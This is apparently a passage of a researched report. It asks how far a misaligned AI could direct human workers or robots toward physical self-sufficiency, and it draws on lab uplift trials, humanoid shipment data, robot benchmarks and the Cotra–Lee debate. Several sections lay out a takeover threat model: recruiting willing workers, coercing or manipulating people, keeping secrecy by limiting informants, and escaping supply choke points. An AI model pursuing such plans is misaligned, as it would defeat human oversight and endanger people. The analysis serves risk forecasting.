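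All three factors also concern how much people produce, mostly in work they already know how to do, so they don't show that an AI could talk a newcomer through an electrician's job.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best test of that kind was a randomised trial in biology in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The organisers then set goals for five tasks but gave no instructions for reaching them, and the judges did not know who had used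 AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of any effect on this measure with much precision. The AI group's chance of success might have been a quarter of the other group's or more than two and a half times as high.

The organisers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction). The forecasts came to about 27% with AI and 12% without.

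Other measures looked better for AI. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a single model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial does not support anything near a tenfold increase.

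AI had helped novices much more with work done on a screen. In one study listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of how far AI helps people with hazardous science, 57 novices became about four times as accurate on purely digital tasks. According to METR (2026), one of the models in the trial had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found researchers used AI a lot but that it helped less in the laboratory.

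However, the trial did not test Cotra's arrangement. Participants had to notice that something was wrong, decide to ask, and describe the problem in words a model could use. Two in five participants with AI never sent it a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text. An AI watching through a head camera could speak up without relying on a novice to know what to ask.

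### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

A later study found that many participants had failed before they began the physical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio of the AI group's conversations and notebooks. The analysis looked closely at one task in which participants first had to choose, on paper, the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them.

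According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the practical stage was 41% of those 29. The original count gave a rate of 21% because it included everyone who had requested the correct materials, which was 56 of the 60 people who requested any. Many of those 56 had also ordered wrong materials. The lower rate made it look as though most had failed for lack of hand skill.

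Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not finish, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded and 17 had a sound plan but still failed. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed even with a sound plan, and the people with sound plans may have been more careful in general. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, which better models can correct without any improvement in the person's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions better.

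The trial is therefore an outdated measure of how much AI can now help a novice. The failures of the 17 who had a sound plan are harder to dismiss, because better advice on materials would not have helped them. A comparable trial with newer models would give better evidence, but such trials are slow. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage. The company's own completed test was small and done entirely on paper.

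### Wires and welds

Trials outside biology are closer to the work an AI would need, but they are small. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions*, Frederiksen (2026) had an AI talk 20 people at a university through a simple repair. Each had a box with a lamp, a coloured sticker and ten numbered wires. They had to tell the AI the sticker's colour, connect the four wires it named and check that the lamp came on. Nineteen succeeded. Few can have guessed the right wires, since there are 210 ways to choose four from ten.

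The AI could not see the box and ran on fairly small models, so a better system could probably handle harder repairs. But the study had no comparison group, so a printed card with two lists of numbers might have worked just as well. People also trusted the system less than in an earlier online version that only showed pictures of the wires. Frederiksen suggests they may have worried about making mistakes with real hardware. An AI directing work on a live power supply would have to overcome much more of that worry, some of it justified.

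Welding is a better test of tacit knowledge, because a good weld depends on small hand movements. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet. It tracked the torch and showed the welder whether the torch's speed, distance and two angles were right. Twenty-four novices tried both the headset and video lessons. They did better with the headset, and the advantage remained in later tests without live guidance, mainly in torch speed and one of the angles.

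So a machine can teach some skills that people usually learn from an instructor at their side. This one used motion sensors and fixed targets, with no language model, and its designers developed it with a welding school over 26 months. The novices practised on flat pieces of metal, which is much easier than repairing a cracked pipe. They kept some of the skill afterwards, so workers directed this way would also gradually come to need the AI less.

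A general version would need an AI that understood what its camera showed. The equipment is already on sale. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes a prototype that uses commercial smart glasses to follow a wearer's progress through a task and offer help. The battery lasts up to five hours. Understanding the picture has been harder. In *From Instructions to Assistance* (2026), researchers showed eight open models a page from an assembly manual and frames from a video, and asked whether the person had finished the step. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An AI that did no better could read out instructions but not supervise the work. These models were small and well behind the best of late 2026, so the result may be weak evidence about current systems.

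### Able and willing

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part. The biology trial paid people by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, but 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. None of the trials tested whether people would work for an AI whose purpose they opposed. An AI can tell a technician which valve to turn, but his skill is no use to it if he refuses.

Lee's version of the earpiece society depends on "willing human bodies", and he hopes people would not put up with it. Cotra considers both defectors, who would help willingly for their own reasons, and people who would be coerced. Planned Obsolescence also raises the possibility that AIs might manipulate people into providing what they need. Coercion would bring back the problem of guarding, because somebody or something would have to stop the workers from leaving. If people did this, the AI would need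 to be sure of them too.

An AI that directs people's work could still find willing workers more easily. Forethought notes that if an AI directs people's movements, one worker may more easily replace another. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 would knowingly work for a misaligned AI. A group of 5,000 specialists in a certain machine would probably include one such person or none, while ten million untrained adults would include about a thousand. If the AI could supply the skill itself, it could choose people only for their willingness, and a worker who threatened to stop would have less power over it. It would still have to find those thousand people, and anyone who turned it down could report it.

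Whether a workforce of that size could keep a secret depends on how likely each member is to reveal it. If a thousand people knew whom they served, and each had an illustrative 1% chance of revealing it within a year, exposure in that year would be almost certain. At the lowest of Grimes's estimates of the individual rate, the chance of exposure would be only about 0.4%.

After an open takeover, the AI would have no secret to keep, and people might go on working without taking its side. The engineers at a power station that supplies both a data centre and a city could not walk out without cutting off their own families' electricity. They might be able to disconnect only the data centre, if nobody stopped them.

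## Robots in place of hired workers

Robots would free an AI from relying on workers who can refuse an order or report it. It would mostly need general-purpose robots, which can do many tasks in places built for people. Humanoid robots come closest to this, but they are still a small part of the industry. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, Chinese companies made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025. Most industrial robots stay in one place and do one job.

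### 38,000 humanoids in nine months

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

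Other firms get different totals for the first half of the year. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites the research company IDC's count of nearly 25,000, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Part of the gap may come from what each firm counts as a humanoid.

Most of these robots do not replace anyone who builds, moves, guards or repairs things. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% went to shows, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% to serving or guiding customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode classes over 70% as industrial and commercial use, but commercial use includes greeting shoppers. Third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport,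 and a Counterpoint analyst described the work in factories and warehouses as still mostly experimental.

American makers are far behind in volume. Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoid robots in 2025, out of just over 13,000 worldwide, according to data from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

### Demonstrations and shifts

Videos of humanoid robots dancing and kickboxing are a poor guide to what they can do at work. MERICS warns that the robots in these videos seldom act on their own and usually follow a preset program or a remote operator. In November 2026, Aktoria Robotics was selling the services of remote operators to companies, which suggests that robots still got stuck at work.

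Toyota's demonstration of a humanoid robot is easy to conflate with its plan to install 400,000 robots from 2028, because the company has not disclosed how many of them will be humanoids. In September 2026 its humanoid ELEY folded T-shirts almost perfectly after about 1,500 practice rounds over two weeks, according to Blake (2026), in *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028*. The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026) reports that the total includes other kinds of robot and replacements for existing equipment, and that 250,000 of the machines would go to partners' factories.

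A few humanoids have done sustained work. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that the G2, made by the Chinese company AGIBOT, ran for 140 hours without a break on an electronics production line, with a success rate of 99.9%. The robot puts tablet computers into a test station and sorts the good ones from the faulty ones. IIoT World reports that it handles 310 tablets an hour and took 36 hours to integrate into the line. At that pace, a 99.9% success rate means about one failure every three hours. If a person had to fix each failure, someone would have to be nearby on every shift.

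Digit robots, made by the American company Agility Robotics, have together worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year. Their jobs include handling bearing parts at a factory in South Carolina. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, when Amazon tried Digit in warehouses, it had to work in partly separated areas because of safety concerns.

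These jobs involve standard objects in places that engineers have prepared, but repairs seldom involve either. MERICS finds that Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts, tasks that technicians do every day. Even in factories, the robots are "only half as efficient as humans", according to the founder of the humanoid maker UBTech.

How often they break down is less certain. The website Robots in Life estimates 800 working hours between software failures, 1,500 for the actuators that move the joints, 2,200 for sensors, 3,000 for batteries and 8,000 for the frame, but it gives no source for these numbers. If they are right and the failures are independent, something would fail about every 350 hours, or every two weeks in a robot that worked day and night. Figure reports that over 80% of its newest robots pass final inspection, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid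 Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. This suggests up to a fifth need more work before they leave the factory.

The website Live in the Future lists the small G1 robot from the Chinese company Unitree at $13,500 and the household robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Industrial models cost more. MERICS puts the average price of Chinese ones at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (€36,000 to €62,500) and the price of Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more.

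### Passing the butter

An AI that bought such robots would have to direct them. Andon Labs, the company behind Luna and Mona, tested this in October 2025. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) explains that robot makers often divide control between two models. A language model plans the next step, and another model turns the plan into movements of joints and grippers. To test the planner alone, Andon Labs chose a wheeled robot without arms, with a base like a robot vacuum cleaner's. The language model could make it drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages.

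The robot's overall job was to bring somebody butter, and the researchers set six tasks.

- Find the packages near the entrance.
- Work out which one held the butter, from signs such as a label about refrigeration.
- Notice that the customer had moved from the place marked on the map, and ask where they were.
- Wait until the customer confirmed taking the butter.
- Plan a long route in steps of at most four metres.
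- Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes.

Six models attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks beforehand did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page.

The people succeeded 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts (40%), and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11, so the ranking of the leading models means little. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be due to chance. No model detected that the customer had moved. The models waited for confirmation in only 10% of attempts, while the people waited in 67%. Grok 4 once left for its charging dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. A version of Gemini trained specially for robots scored 27%, below the general model.

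Some mistakes could have caused damage. In one case, while trying to warn people about some stairs, the model drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge.

These scores are out of date, since they come from models more than a year old, but they still show where the difficulty lay. People did well with the same robot, so the models' failures came from planning, perception and attention to others. Better software can improve all three without changing the robot.

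### Fetching the beach ball

Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot show how quickly that can happen. In the first round, held in August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams of four. None was an expert in robotics, and only one team could use Claude. The teams spent a day trying to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without human steering (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

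The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team dismissed the easiest method because of wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch a ball by itself. The experiment lasted one day and had only one team on each side, so it could not measure Claude's benefit precisely.

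*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second round from June 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved commands and let the model go on to each new task. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed in 2025. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, had got stuck connecting to the robot when Anthropic tried it alone.

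Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand could nudge the ball back to the start because they saw it drift and corrected their next movement. A researcher with more experience of robots also wrote a program that worked, so the robot's hardware was adequate.

The second round suggests that an AI that buys an unfamiliar robot may need somebody to unpack it and plug it in, but no longer an engineer to connect it to software. The test did not involve the harder problem of controlling each joint, and this robot had no hands. Ilie and colleagues themselves say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

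### When a robot costs less than a wage

Whether a robot is worth buying depends on more than its price. For each hour of work that a person would otherwise do, a robot costs

(P / H + R + S) / q

where P is its price, H the hours it works before it wears out, R the cost of repairs per hour and S the cost of supervision per hour. The last term, q, is its output as a share of a person's. A hired worker costs a wage plus supervision.

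Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, which is $5 an hour. It also needs $3 of repairs an hour and does half as much work per hour as a person. One attendant on $30 an hour looks after ten robots, adding $3 an hour for each. The robot then costs (5 + 3 + 3) / 0.5, or $22, for work that takes a person an hour. A worker on $20 an hour, with one supervisor on $30 for every ten workers, costs $23. The two cost about the same, and the table shows how changing one of these numbers affects the comparison.

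| Case | Cost of one person-hour of work | Attendants needed to replace ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $22 | 2 |
| The robot costs $100,000 | $32 | 2 |
| The robot is free | $12 | 2 |
| Repairs cost twice as much | $28 | 2 |
| The robot wears out after 2,000 hours | $62 | 2 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $11 | 1 |
| One attendant for every 100 robots | $17 | 0.2 |
| One attendant for every robot | $76 | 20 |
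| One attendant for every robot, and the robot is free | $66 | 20 |

If the robot lasts, whether it costs less than a hired worker for the same work depends mainly on how many robots one attendant can look after. With the other figures in the example, the robot costs less only if each attendant can look after at least nine. If the robot worked as fast as a person, three would be enough. A short working life can also make the robot cost more than the worker, but a lower purchase price helps little.

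MERICS cites a simpler calculation by the Chinese firm Guotai Securities, which considers a humanoid worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay at 80,000 yuan a year. That price is about a third to a half of the current average. The calculation leaves out supervision and appears to assume that one robot replaces one worker. A robot that did half as much as a worker in each shift would have to cost 80,000 yuan or work two shifts a day to be worth buying.

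A misaligned AI might be willing to pay $76 an hour for work that nobody could report, but at that price every robot still has an attendant beside it. Because the robots work at half speed, the AI would need twenty attendants to replace ten workers, doubling the number of people who might talk. It could watch the cameras and plan the work itself, leaving the attendants only the jobs that need hands, such as freeing a jammed gripper. The amount of hands-on work therefore determines how much secrecy the AI gains by using robots, and largely determines how much money it saves.

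### From five months to about a year

Robots that could build more robots would increase in number without needing wages. Forethought estimates how quickly their number might double at first, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it. The estimate covers humanoids and all the other machines involved in production, since no single robot could copy itself. Forethought instead expects a set of factories, each making parts for the next.

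Its preferred method asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as their own equipment.

doubling time = value of the equipment / value added per year

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with physical capital worth $5.4 trillion, which implies a doubling time of about two years. (Forethought's page prints billions instead of trillions, and its summary table inverts the ratio.) This estimate is too optimistic because large factories can take more than a year to build and because it leaves out the cost of human labour. Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour cost. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

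The other method asks how soon a humanoid would earn back the cost of making it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn six times that, or $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months

Forethought then corrects this figure, mostly upwards. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's cost is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so the charge would be ten times as high. If doubling took two years, the charge would be five times as high, but the robots would also have earned nearly five times as much as in five months, so the two increases roughly cancel out. (Forethought says the robots would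 have earned six times as much, but 24 months is 4.8 times five months.)

Building faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling every five months would require finishing one in weeks. These two corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. If human office work makes up half the cost of a robot and AI can do that work almost for free, the doubling time halves, to about a year or less.

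The main text gives a figure on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer because the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and Forethought's best precedents for fast growth, such as solar panels and smartphones, doubled in about two. The factor of six for the robot's output also looks generous, given that UBTech estimates its humanoids are half as efficient as people.

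There are now over 60,000 humanoids. Their number would have to double about nine times to reach 30 million, the illustrative size of the workforce behind today's AI. That would take nine years if each doubling took one year, and eighteen if each took two. It could take less time, because Forethought expects growth to speed up as production gets cheaper. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, as data for the whole economy suggest, and the first doubling took a year, all nine would take about five years. These periods begin only once robots can do all the physical work involved in making robots.

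### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and could come sooner. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Hands are one reason for the gap between robots and human workers. Lee notes that a human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He thinks today's humanoids are nowhere near this. Cotra accepts that poor hands might be a limit, but thinks robots are more likely held back by their brains. She wants to know whether $100 million could buy a really good hand, or whether nobody knows how to make one.

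The two tests partly support Cotra, because people using the same robots did better than the models. But neither robot had hands, so the tests do not address Lee's best example.

Lee's other objection concerns durability and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor is no use to a business. Lee learned to be cautious from Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later they had not, although they needed no great breakthrough. Once a humanoid has all the abilities of a person, Lee would still expect it to take ten to twenty years before there were 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

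Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but doubts that reliability improves as predictably. He compares the problem to self-driving cars, where Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years before the conversation, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

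Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would follow the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots, and the share of work that machines do throughout the AI supply chain. Lee would follow the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy robot hands.

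By that test, the evidence from 2026 somewhat favours Cotra. Shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled in the first half of the year, and some models cost less than a car. But Lee meant robots that could take over a growing share of jobs, and most of those shipped so far entertain people, serve customers or help researchers. The far larger number of industrial robots also fits his expectation that simple machines will do most of a task while a person brings the parts and fixes what breaks. There is too little evidence on repair to settle the question. Cotra adds that AI might avoid the problem by inventing tiny self-copying machines based on biology, which would make the record of humanoids a poor guide. Lee doubts that such discoveries would come quickly.

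### Robots beside workers

As robots improve, an AI's dependence on people would probably change in stages, though not at the same time for all four kinds of physical work. Robots today are mostly tools that people work beside. An AI with money can buy or rent machines that carry boxes or feed a production line, so the same crew can do more. It still needs the crew for wiring and most repairs, including those in data centres.

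The first robots may even increase a power-seeking AI's risk of exposure, because its hired workers still see as much as before and the robot seller now has a name, a payment and a delivery address. Renting costs less than buying but creates a continuing relationship with the robot's owner. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts special platforms to manage and maintain rented humanoids. A misaligned AI that used one would be renting its workforce, as well as its computers, from someone else.

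### People for exceptions

In a later stage, robots would do the routine work and people would step in only when something unusual happened. An AI with money could then get most moving work, and much of the simpler maintenance, done without a large staff. In the example above, replacing 100 workers would take 200 robots and 20 attendants. If each person involved knew something reportable and had the illustrative 1% yearly chance of revealing it, the chance of a disclosure within a year would fall from 63% to 18%.

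The remaining workers would be harder to replace, however. They would handle problems the robots could not, such as a burnt-out switch or a fault nobody has seen before, so an AI would stop needing couriers well before it stopped needing electricians. Each attendant would also have more power, since ten robots might stop if one person stayed at home. But the AI could afford to pay twenty people extremely well.

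Guarding might change most, because a robot, unlike a hired guard, obeys whoever controls its software. If robots could do more than patrol and raise the alarm, they would solve the problem of guards' loyalty, which money could not. They would not help against a power cut, and they would need electricity to recharge.

Someone else may also control the robots' software. eWeek reports that Figure's robots send large amounts of data from their work back to the company, which uses it to improve the AI model that runs them. A robot like that could expose its user even if no person decided to report them. Makers that update and service their robots could also stop them by switching off an account or refusing a spare part. The second round of Project Fetch begins to suggest that an AI might write its own software for a robot, but it would still need a source of replacement parts, such as elbow motors.

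Authorities trying to trace robots would have few companies to ask. Five makers accounted for about 85% of humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to INFOX.ru, and most of the leading Chinese makers use products from the American chip company Nvidia. The industry may become less concentrated as it grows, and used robots would be harder to trace than new ones.

### Robots that repair and build robots

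In the last stage, robots would repair one another and run the factories that make them. A post by Cotra on Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three milestones on the way. At the first, adequacy, machines can just barely keep up some production with every human gone. At parity, removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed production up. So far, output in every major industry would fall to nothing without people.

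To be self-sufficient, AI would only need to be adequate at producing AI. Cotra thinks that once AIs had the skills, the main remaining task would be to build enough robots and put them in enough places. Lee thinks this would take decades.

Money would matter a great deal just before this point but very little afterward. It would buy land, machine tools and the first generation of robots, all of which involve permits, contracts and suppliers. Even a factory without workers would depend on other companies for parts. MERICS notes that three firms, one German and two Japanese, supply 90% of the ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A suspicious government could stop such deliveries without an informant. The AI would remain vulnerable to this until its own factories could make every part that wears out.

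Once robots could do all the work the AI needed, strikes and informants would do much less to limit it. People could still find the factories, because they would be large and use a lot of power, but would have to shut them down by force.

It may be hard to tell when robots can first manage without human workers. Cotra makes this point about AI research. She expects companies to keep their human researchers long after AIs could just about manage alone, because people would still speed up the work. The same would be true of chip factories and power stations. If staff were still working at these sites, a government could go on believing that the AI needed them after it no longer did.
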